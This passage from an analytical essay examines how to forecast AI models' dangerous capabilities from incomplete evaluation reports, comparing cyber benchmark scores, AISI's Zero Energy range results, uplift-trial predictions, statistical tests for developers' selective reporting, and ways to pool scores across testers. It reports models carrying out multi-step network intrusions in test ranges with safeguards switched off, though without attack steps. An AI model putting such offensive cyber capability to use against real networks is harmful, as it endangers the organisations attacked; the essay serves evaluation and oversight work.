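- whether a later score comes from VCT-v2, a newer version on which Astra scored 57.7%.

The last point is easy to miss because Astra's scores on the two versions are almost identical. Other models' scores need not be.

For now, keeping the Claude scores as a separate series is safer, since Anthropic says it has changed the test only to keep it compatible with its tools and infrastructure. A combined analysis can include Astra as an interval from 55.8% to 63.1%, with some allowance for the missing details. The Claude series is still of little use for measuring the speed of progress, because all four models came out between late May and late July 2026 and differ in size and cost as well as date.

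### CyScenarioBench

Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can carry out a cyber operation with many dependent steps. Irregular ran the test on OpenAI's models, while Anthropic ran it in-house on its own models.

| Model | Tester | Challenges | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 9 | 3.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 9 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irregular | 10 | 27% |
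| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 9 | 33.7% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 | 47.0% |
| Astra | Irregular | 10 | 59% |

Anthropic used a subset of nine challenges. If these are nine of Irregular's ten, Astra's average on them would be between 54% and 66%. Its average of 59% on all ten means its success rates sum to 5.9, and the tenth challenge contributed between 0 and 1 of that. By the same calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol's average would be between 19% and 30%.

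Astra therefore stays ahead of Mythos 5, and Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, whichever challenge Anthropic left out. The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is unclear.

These bounds account only for the choice of challenges. An analyst would also need each tester's limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts per challenge, the software connecting the model to the test, and the exact model version. Anthropic turned its safeguards off, but Irregular doesn't say which safeguards were active. More generous limits could plausibly explain some of the 12-point gap between Mythos 5 and Astra. There are no published scores from both testers for the same model, so an analyst can't estimate the effect by comparing them.

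Readers also have to check which statistic they are looking at. Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Comparing Astra's nine out of ten with Mythos 5's 47.0%, which is a different statistic, would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

ExploitBench, a public test with 41 browser vulnerabilities, has a similar problem. OpenAI credits a model with everything it achieves across five attempts at a vulnerability, and gives full marks if any attempt reaches the final goal. Astra scored 100% under this rule. Mythos 5 scored 78% on Anthropic's corresponding measure, which uses three attempts. NIST charts Kimi K3's success rate with 95% confidence intervals. An analyst should convert all three results to one rule before comparing them, and the conversion requires the results of individual attempts.

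Difficulty labels don't provide a common scale either. Irregular groups the challenges in FrontierCyber, another of its tests, by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If a developer reports only that its model solved a "hard" challenge, readers can't infer that the model could solve most of the easier ones.

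### When outside and in-house tests disagree

Opus 5 did much worse than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's exploit-writing tests. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. But AISI found that the two models performed similarly when attacking simulated networks.

Both findings can be right, because AISI built these networks, known as cyber ranges, with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model can therefore get far in them without being the best at writing new exploits. But an analyst who used AISI's results to fill in a missing Firefox score would have predicted almost no difference between the models, when the actual difference was 36 percentage points.

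AISI's results also depend on whether one compares best attempts or averages. On a range called Doing Life, Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, the furthest of any model at the time, while Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. But Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than either. Reporting only whether each model solved the range would omit these differences, because none of the three did.

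In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them a goal without further guidance. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

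The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Forecasters therefore have a success rate that went from 0% to 100% with no values in between. This result shows that Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but not by how much, and it can't distinguish between the two Astra models. The number of runs also matters, because three successes in three runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, while ten in ten would raise that limit to 74%.

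Time and cost are more informative than the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra. The newer model was almost three times as fast, which the success rate does not show. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

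The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or larger budgets could bring out more ability. But some features of the test made it easier. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no defenders. I think the result is strong evidence of a large improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol, but not a lower bound on how the models would do against the range AISI meant to build.

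### Which models outsiders get to test

Outside evaluators don't test a random sample of models. So far, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too. Evaluators with limited staff tend to concentrate on new flagships. A relation fitted to flagship models may therefore predict small models' results poorly, and a trend fitted to outside scores alone describes frontier models rather than a developer's typical release.

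Outside results can also come out long after a model's release. AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after Astra's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's. An analyst plotting a trend should date each result by the model's release, because dating by publication would make the two Astra models appear to have reached this level on the same day.

For some risks, there may be no outside score. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, even though its own judgement in this area relied heavily on a small number of human experts. It did give outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as those from autonomous action. Imputation can't fill in the missing chemical and biological assessment, but an outside reviewer with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence could at least check its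 reasoning without running new tests.

Government testing doesn't necessarily produce public data. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the testing framework by the start of August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential, with no indication of when the White House might publish it.

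Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra, but if another company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its model did well, did badly or was never reviewed. Such reviews may improve security, but they add nothing to a forecaster's dataset unless someone publishes the results.

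### Predicting human trials from benchmark scores

The most expensive missing results come from uplift trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that such a trial can take months, while new models appear much faster. They propose predicting the result from cheaper benchmarks:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

U is the uplift ratio, the average performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. Analysts would estimate the coefficients from past trials, and developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a threshold.

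Predicting uplift from benchmark scores is like imputing it from outside scores, and it has the same shortage of data. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of uplift on harmful tasks, but only five give a ratio. Those five contain nine ratios in total, from different tasks and groups of participants. A regression on three benchmarks and a constant would have to estimate four coefficients from those nine ratios.

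The ratios are also noisy. In two trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ratios of 2.1 and 1.5, and only the higher one was statistically significant. On a virology task, its ratio was 1.32. These differences are as large as many of the differences between models, so a regression could easily attribute the effect of a change in task or participants to a better benchmark score.

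Another difficulty is that U is a ratio, so it is infinite if people without the model can't do the task at all. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat an infinite value as a warning that the model has given people a new capability, but a linear regression can't use it. An analyst could instead predict the two groups' scores separately.

Researchers can't ethically run trials on the most dangerous tasks, so they also need harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that results on a substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation on similar tasks. This is a low bar, because a prediction that explains exactly 25% still has a typical error 87% as large as that from always guessing the average. Their appendix suggests an even weaker standard, a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

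Benchmarks can also miss whatever makes a model useful to people. The regression would probably predict at least as much uplift for Opus 5 as for Mythos 5, given Opus 5's automated biology scores, although Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable in this area. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, the predicted uplift stops rising even if the real uplift continues to rise.

Developers could still use such predictions to decide which models need a trial, provided they take the error into account. Suppose the threshold is a ratio of 2, the prediction is 1.7 and its standard error is 0.35. There is still roughly a one-in-five chance that the true ratio is above the threshold, which is a good reason to run the trial if the risk is severe.

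## Can selective reporting be detected from what is published?

Imputing a missing score requires a guess about why it is missing, and the hardest possibility to handle is that the developer saw the score and left it out. Published results can sometimes provide evidence of this. An analyst works out which patterns would be common if developers ignored the results when choosing what to publish, then checks whether the actual pattern would be rare under that assumption.

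A rare pattern doesn't establish that anyone meant to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the reported scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with the scores the same models got when the prompt was varied. Most of the reported scores were above the median. A developer could cause this in good faith by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Either way, a forecaster needs to know that the reported scores are too favourable.

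### Methods from medicine and economics

Medical researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, one side of the wide end is empty. Egger's test checks for this with a regression:

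effect = a + b × standard error

If b is clearly different from zero, small studies report different effects from large ones.

The answer can be ambiguous, as it was in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated review of experiments on people working with AI. In its October run, smaller experiments reported larger benefits of giving people an AI system (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from a funnel plot, found none missing. An earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), also found funnel-plot asymmetry for this outcome.

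A funnel plot needs many estimates of the same effect. A system card has scores on different tests, and their standard errors depend mostly on the number of questions. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges and CVE Rediscovery has 1,829, so if the shorter test is also harder, the funnel will be lopsided even without selective reporting. Verdicts can't be plotted. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review that counts how many reports claim an improvement, rejects funnel plots for this reason and instead records which kinds of outcome each report mentions. An analyst could similarly record which risk domains each system card mentions.

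Economists and psychologists also use p-curves, which plot the distribution of the statistically significant p-values in a literature. Real effects produce many very small p-values, while researchers who adjust their analyses until they reach significance produce a cluster just under 0.05. The method is uninformative when every effect is large compared with its standard error. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) reports no p-curve test because some estimates were up to 1,775 standard errors from zero. Differences between AI models can also be large compared with their standard errors. For example, Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the 869 challenges of ExploitGym is more than five standard errors.

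The test for excess significance, which John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed in 2007, transfers somewhat better. If ten studies each have a 50% chance of detecting an effect, about five should succeed, and ten successes would be suspicious (p = 0.001). For system cards, an analyst could use outside scores to estimate each model's chance of being above a threshold. If three models have chances of 70%, 80% and 90% and the developer reports all three as below, the probability of that result is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the errors in the three estimates are independent, which they won't be if all three rely on the same faulty conversion from outside to in-house scores.

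Selection models, which the statistician Larry Hedges developed for meta-analysis, describe the publication process directly. Let f(y) be the density of results before selection and w(y) the probability that a result y is published. The density of published results is then

f(y) × w(y) / ∫ f(y) w(y) dy

*The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) simulates a simple case in which w is 1 for significant results and 0.1 for the rest. If f is smooth, published results near the cutoff are ten times as dense on the significant side as on the other, and the size of this jump gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

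Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy described two ways to estimate w in 2019. The first uses studies of differing precision and assumes the true effects are unrelated to the standard errors, so it fails on system cards for the same reason as the funnel plot. The second uses replications. When an original study and its replication are equally precise and nobody selects on the result, each is equally likely to have the higher estimate. If journals publish only original studies with high estimates, the replications will tend to have lower estimates. An outside evaluation of the same model can serve as the replication.

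The most direct method is to compare what researchers planned to report with what they published. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues did this for 102 Danish medical trials and found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. AI developers rarely publish such plans. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers register in advance examples of results that would signal more risk than expected. Until they do, the closest substitute for a plan is the developer's previous system card.

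Four tests seem better suited to system cards. The first two are proposals, since no one seems to have published work applying them to system cards. Researchers have applied versions of the last two to commercial benchmarks.

### Scores just below a threshold

The first test counts exact scores in a narrow window around their thresholds. Under the null hypothesis, a score in the window is equally likely to fall above or below its threshold. A surplus just below the threshold could mean that a developer reran an evaluation until the score came in under it, or published exact scores only when they were reassuring. The analyst needs the scores and thresholds, and must choose the window before looking at the data.

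If all n scores in the window fall below the threshold, the one-sided p-value is 0.5ⁿ. Five out of five gives 0.031, but four out of four gives 0.063, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The last column below assumes that selective reporting raises the chance of a score falling below the threshold from 50% to 80%.

| Scores in the window | Number below needed for p < 0.05 | p-value at that number | Chance of detecting the selection |
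|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not possible | | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 80% |

With ten scores, this kind of test would usually miss even strong selection. The problem also occurs in much larger literatures. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* applied the test, which economists call a caliper test, to estimates near the cutoff for significance. At the standard width, only three estimates were in the window. Even if all three had been above the cutoff, the p-value would have been 0.125, so no result at that width could have been significant.

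Five scores in the cards discussed so far fell close to their thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored just above its threshold on AI research tasks and just below on software problems and biology uplift. GPT-6 Sol scored just below on laboratory knowledge, and Opus 5 scored just above on a virology task. Three are below and two above, which is as even a split as five scores allow. They are not a systematic sample, though, and a proper test would need every score and threshold the two companies have published.

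Bunching can have innocent causes. A developer that wants an early warning may set its threshold slightly above what it expects the next model to score. Some thresholds are also at or near the maximum score. Anthropic's DNA screening benchmark requires ten successes out of ten, so no model can exceed the threshold.

The window may also be too wide. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points and an average 10 points below the threshold. Then, even without selection, 62% of scores within 5 points of the threshold will be below it, and the probability that all five are below it rises from 0.031 to 0.09. A window of 2 points would reduce the 62% to 55% but contain fewer scores.

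The choice of baseline affects how strongly a significant result supports selective reporting. Five out of five is about ten times as likely under the selection assumed in the table as under a fair coin, but less than four times as likely as under the 62% rate expected without selective reporting.

### Tests missing from the next card

For the second test, the analyst lists the evaluations in one card, measures how far each score was from its threshold, and records which evaluations are missing from the next card. The null hypothesis is that closeness to the threshold doesn't affect whether an evaluation disappears. Suppose four of a card's ten evaluations scored close to their thresholds, and the next card omits three of those four and one of the other six.

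The difference between those rates, 75% and 17%, has a p-value of 0.12, because 25 of the 210 ways to choose four missing evaluations include at least three of the close ones. If all four missing evaluations were the close ones, the p-value would be 1/210, or 0.005. An analyst would usually need to combine several pairs of cards to detect selective reporting.

OpenAI's advanced biology tests showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer to the threshold on the gene-therapy virus test that the company kept than on the DNA design test that it retired. With only two tests, though, the model would be closer to the threshold on the kept test half the time by chance.

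The main innocent explanation is saturation. If a threshold is at 90%, a score close to it is also close to the maximum, and the developer may want a harder test. An analyst can check this by comparing evaluations whose thresholds are in the middle of the scale, or by controlling for each score's distance from the maximum.

A developer that wants to hide a bad result will react to the new model's score, but outsiders know only the previous model's. If the previous model scored 20 points below a test's threshold, the new one might still have scored well above it, so an analyst should also repeat the comparison using predicted scores for the new model.

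### Comparison with outside scores

The third test takes two forms. If the developer and an outsider have run the same evaluation on the same model, the null hypothesis is that their scores differ only by chance. If outsiders have run evaluations that the developer left out, the null hypothesis is that the model did no better or worse on those, relative to expectations, than on the ones the developer disclosed. Using outside scores for both the disclosed and the omitted evaluations avoids mistaking a difference between testers for selective disclosure.

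Epoch AI carried out the first comparison on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch substituted a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven comparisons are below.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
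| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation seems rare. The data support a weaker conclusion, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a single developer's score would have had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. Six of the seven scores are above Epoch's (one-sided p = 0.0625), and the average difference is 1.1 points.

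The test may also be too lenient. Choosing 198 questions would produce standard errors of roughly this size, but both sides used the same questions, so much of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing the results question by question would be more sensitive.

SPAR Research, a site presenting a larger comparison by research fellows, reports that developers' own scores are on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones. But its methodology page, *How We Built This*, gives an example with a difference of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the average. The project used a language model to match names and test conditions across databases, and its own audit found 27 methodological issues. Until someone resolves the contradiction, Epoch's smaller table is the better evidence.

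Different test settings can innocently explain even large gaps between a developer's score and an outsider's. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to settings such as the prompt, which testers often don't report. To address this, outsiders can run the test under many reasonable settings and see where the developer's score falls in the resulting distribution, as the prompt study of embedding models suggests.

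For most models, the necessary outside scores don't exist. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Outside results can also be published selectively. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit clauses that would let a developer keep an evaluator's adverse findings from the public, leaving only a statement that a review took place. If only the favourable reviews were published, they would agree well with the developer's own results.

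### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they don't

The fourth test is whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers choose to report. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a statistical model that places models and benchmarks on one capability scale. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. The null hypothesis is that capability estimated from these benchmarks is no higher than capability estimated from the others.

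The benchmarks that developers had never reported tended to be newer and harder. To make the groups comparable, Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which left nine that developers had reported. They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks that had scores for the most models.

Estimates from two separate sets of benchmarks are not automatically on the same scale, so the researchers put one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets. They repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor in turn. On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper equates this with a sixth of a year of progress, though at its long-run rate of 0.55 units per year it would be a little over a fifth.

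To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two equal sets, 100 times for each anchor, and measured the difference each time. Random splits often produced differences about as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors and averaged 0.22. The researchers concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

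The test could easily have missed an advantage of three months, so its result does not show that developers don't do these things. If the random differences were roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the real difference would have had to be about 0.19 units to be significant if the p-values are two-sided, or 0.26 if they are one-sided. At 0.55 units per year, that is four to six months of progress.

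A significant difference would also have had several possible explanations. Developers might choose benchmarks on which their models do well, or train for the benchmarks they report. A more innocent explanation is that they may report what customers care about and improve their models in those areas. The reported group includes tests of software engineering and computer use, while the unreported one includes a geography game, computer-aided design and the factory-building game Factorio. A model built for programmers could do better on the reported group even if its developer neither picked favorable benchmarks nor trained for them.

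The test also can't detect a developer that skips a benchmark its rivals report, because one report by any developer puts the benchmark in the reported group for all of them. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its authors. The paper discloses this, and the code is public.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found much stronger evidence of selection on Chatbot Arena, but they did so by observing hidden models that published scores alone would not have revealed. From January to March 2025 they crawled about 5,800 of the site's comparisons, in which models appear under temporary names, and collected the models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 if the site's separate ranking for vision models is included.

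Ratings on the site come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and assumes an unbiased sample of them. Publishing only the best of several private variants breaks this assumption. In a simulation, one developer tested several models and published only the best. It overtook a rival that submitted a single model, even though the rival's models were stronger on average.

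LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. By its count, it had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers work, test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

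The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. The paper's text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but its summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note supporting the operators' case, argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that choosing a variant that really is better is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

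These estimates measure partly different things, because the simulation includes real differences between variants, whereas LMArena's estimate includes only luck. Among 50 equally good variants, the highest rating is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. The identical copies that Singh and colleagues submitted had standard errors of about 10, which would double the gain. The ratings of those two copies were statistically compatible, as the operators say, but selecting the highest rating still introduces an upward bias.

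LMArena adds that luck affects a rating less as new users vote. If a developer chooses a variant after 2,000 votes and it then receives 2,000 more, the effect of luck on its combined rating falls by half. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the company planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes after release. This is a sensible correction, but system cards have no equivalent, and a lucky score on a fixed set of questions stays in the card unless someone runs the test again.

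The operators' defence of choosing the best variant also assumes that the developer releases the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Private testing can raise ratings not only through selection but also by giving developers users' prompts to train on. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. The paper's published version, from the NeurIPS conference, maintains that undisclosed private testing benefited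 a handful of providers.

Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a lead could survive. Their calculation resembles one Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979 for how many unpublished null results would overturn a finding in psychology. Yang and Chen apply theirs to the top-ranked model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its lead would survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. In the public model families they curated, the least correlated pairs had correlations of at most 0.792 on the same score. They stress that such a result does not show whether the developer tested any hidden variants.

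### From commercial benchmarks to dangerous capabilities

Developers want high scores on commercial benchmarks, so an analyst knows which direction to check. On a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer may prefer a low score to avoid costly safeguards, or a high score to help sell a cybersecurity product. A two-sided test allows for both motives but doubles the p-value. Five out of five scores on the same side of a threshold then give p = 0.0625, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six out of six (p = 0.031).

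The split between reported and unreported benchmarks would need the same change, because a developer worried about regulation might report the tests that make its model look less capable. The existing study, by Ho and colleagues, provides little evidence on this because only one of the 41 benchmarks they classified, a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, resembles a dangerous capability evaluation.

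Developers are also less likely to be caught misreporting biology and cyber results. Anyone with access to a model can rerun GPQA Diamond, so a developer that inflates its score risks embarrassment within days. But many biology and cyber evaluations are private, and outsiders often can't get the model without its safeguards. Close agreement on a public science test is therefore weak evidence of how developers report results that outsiders can't check.

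Poor elicitation can also make a dangerous-capability score too low, even if the developer publishes every number it has. The bunching and omission tests might miss this, but an outside evaluation with better elicitation could detect it.

Running many tests for suspicious patterns raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who applies four independent tests to each of five developers, at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if all five report neutrally. Publishing the tests, windows and thresholds before the next round of system cards would make a positive result much more credible. The bunching test still could not be applied to a developer that publishes only verdicts, because it requires scores.

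## Can reports from different developers be placed on one capability scale?

Item response theory could pool the results in system cards. Statisticians use it to compare students who sat different exams. A student with 70% on an easy exam may know less than one with 50% on a hard exam, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together. Two models don't need results on the same tests, as long as results from enough other models link the tests they were given.

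A model that pools reports from different developers has to specify how capability produces scores, how capability grows at each developer, how testers differ, and how it treats qualitative verdicts and omitted results.

### Capability, difficulty and steepness

Let p be the score a model should get on an evaluation, leaving chance aside. The starting equation is

logit(p) = a × (θ − d)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the range from 0% to 100% into a scale without limits. θ is the model's latent capability, d is the evaluation's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If d is 2 and a is 1.5, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score 18%, 50% and 82%. On a steeper test the scores would be further apart.

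Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI measured some of the scores itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside sources, whose conditions varied. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

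A computer fits the equation by finding the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every steepness is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate.

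On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The estimates rise roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. When the researchers repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

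Predictions of individual scores are less precise, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A predicted score of 45% is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a 50% threshold. Accuracy also improves with the number of models tested on a benchmark. The fit explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data don't show which shape is correct.

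For dangerous capabilities, the most serious weakness is that scores at the bottom of the curve barely change with capability. Ho and colleagues note that most scores on Cybench, the one set of hacking challenges in their data, cluster at low values. When a × (θ − d) is −4, the expected score is 1.8%, and when it is −6, the expected score is 0.25%. A large difference in capability therefore changes the score by less than two points, which is far below the typical error. Ho and colleagues also think the fit overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Such a fit would have given forecasters little warning of a jump like the one on AISI's Zero Energy range.

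### A trend for each developer

The second part of the model describes how capability changes over time. For a model released by developer j at time t, in years,

θ = A_j + B_j × t + u

A_j is the developer's level at t = 0, and B_j is its yearly gain. The term u is how far the model lies above or below its developer's trend, and is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s_u. A small, cheap model would usually have a negative u.

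The developers' trends vary around a common one:

A_j ~ N(A, s_A²) and B_j ~ N(B, s_B²)

The symbol ~ N means "follows a normal distribution with this mean and variance". A and B describe the average developer, while s_A and s_B measure how much developers differ. Statisticians call a model with such layers hierarchical.

Estimates for developers with few results then borrow information from the rest. Suppose the average gain is 0.55 units a year and s_B is 0.15. If one developer's few scores suggest a gain of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, the combined estimate is 0.64, much closer to the average than to the developer's own figure. This is sensible if the developer is typical and its data are noisy, but a company may publish little because its progress is unusual. Five or six developers are also too few to estimate s_B well, so the amount of borrowing depends heavily on the analyst's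 assumptions.

### An offset for each tester

Testers differ in the tools, time and number of attempts they allow, and in how they score refusals. The third part of the model adds an offset h_r for tester r:

logit(p) = a × (θ + h_r − d)

A positive offset means that models score higher when that tester evaluates them. The offset is set by tester rather than by developer because an outside laboratory can test several companies' models. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted has no tester offset, and where a model had several scores from different settings, they used the highest.

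Developers mostly test their own models, which makes it hard to place their results on one scale. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a private test, and each developer's model scores 50% on its own test. The two models could be equally capable, or Birch's model could be three units more capable and its test three units harder. Adding 3 to the capability of every Birch model and to the difficulty of every Birch test leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so more private tests wouldn't help. The analyst also can't compare how fast the developers are improving, because Birch's units could be larger or smaller than Alder's.

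Now suppose both developers run the same test, which has a steepness of 1. Alder's model scores 50% and Birch's scores 73%. On the logit scale these are 0 and 1.0, so

(θ_B + h_B) − (θ_A + h_A) = 1.0

The models are now on one scale, but the gap between them still combines differences in capability with differences in testing. Birch's model could be a full unit more capable, or the two could be equally capable and Birch could have given its model better tools. An outside laboratory could separate these explanations by running the test on both models under the same conditions. If it measures 55% for Alder's model and 62% for Birch's, the logits are 0.20 and 0.49.

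| Evidence | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Private tests only | Nothing about the gap |
| One shared test, run by each developer on its own model | Capability gap + offset gap = 1.0 |
| The same test, also run by one outsider on both models | Capability gap = 0.29, offset gap = 0.71 |

The answer is still imprecise. If the outsider's test has 100 questions, the standard error of the capability gap is also about 0.29. Testing one model from each developer measures only the gap between those two models. To compare speeds, the analyst needs at least two models from each developer on the shared test, preferably far apart in capability.

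Without the outsider, the analyst can only assume that offsets are probably small. Suppose the analyst gives the capability gap a standard deviation of 1 before seeing any scores. If each offset has a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated capability gap is 0.85, give or take 0.39. If each offset has a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate drops to 0.58, give or take 0.65. Even a test with ten thousand questions would not show which offset standard deviation is right.

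A constant offset does not affect a developer's own trend. But if a developer's elicitation improves by 0.1 units a year, its apparent yearly gain is 0.1 units larger, and only repeated outside tests can reveal this.

Real offsets seem to vary widely with the kind of test. Epoch AI found an average gap of 1.1 points on GPQA Diamond, which is an offset of only 0.07 units at a score of 80% and a steepness of 1. But on control of written reasoning, AISI's figures were 1.6 logits above OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.1 logits above for Astra. The two organisations' tests may also differ in difficulty, which would look the same as an offset in the data. Giving each tester a separate offset for each kind of test is safer, though estimating them takes even more shared results.

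### Anchor evaluations in practice

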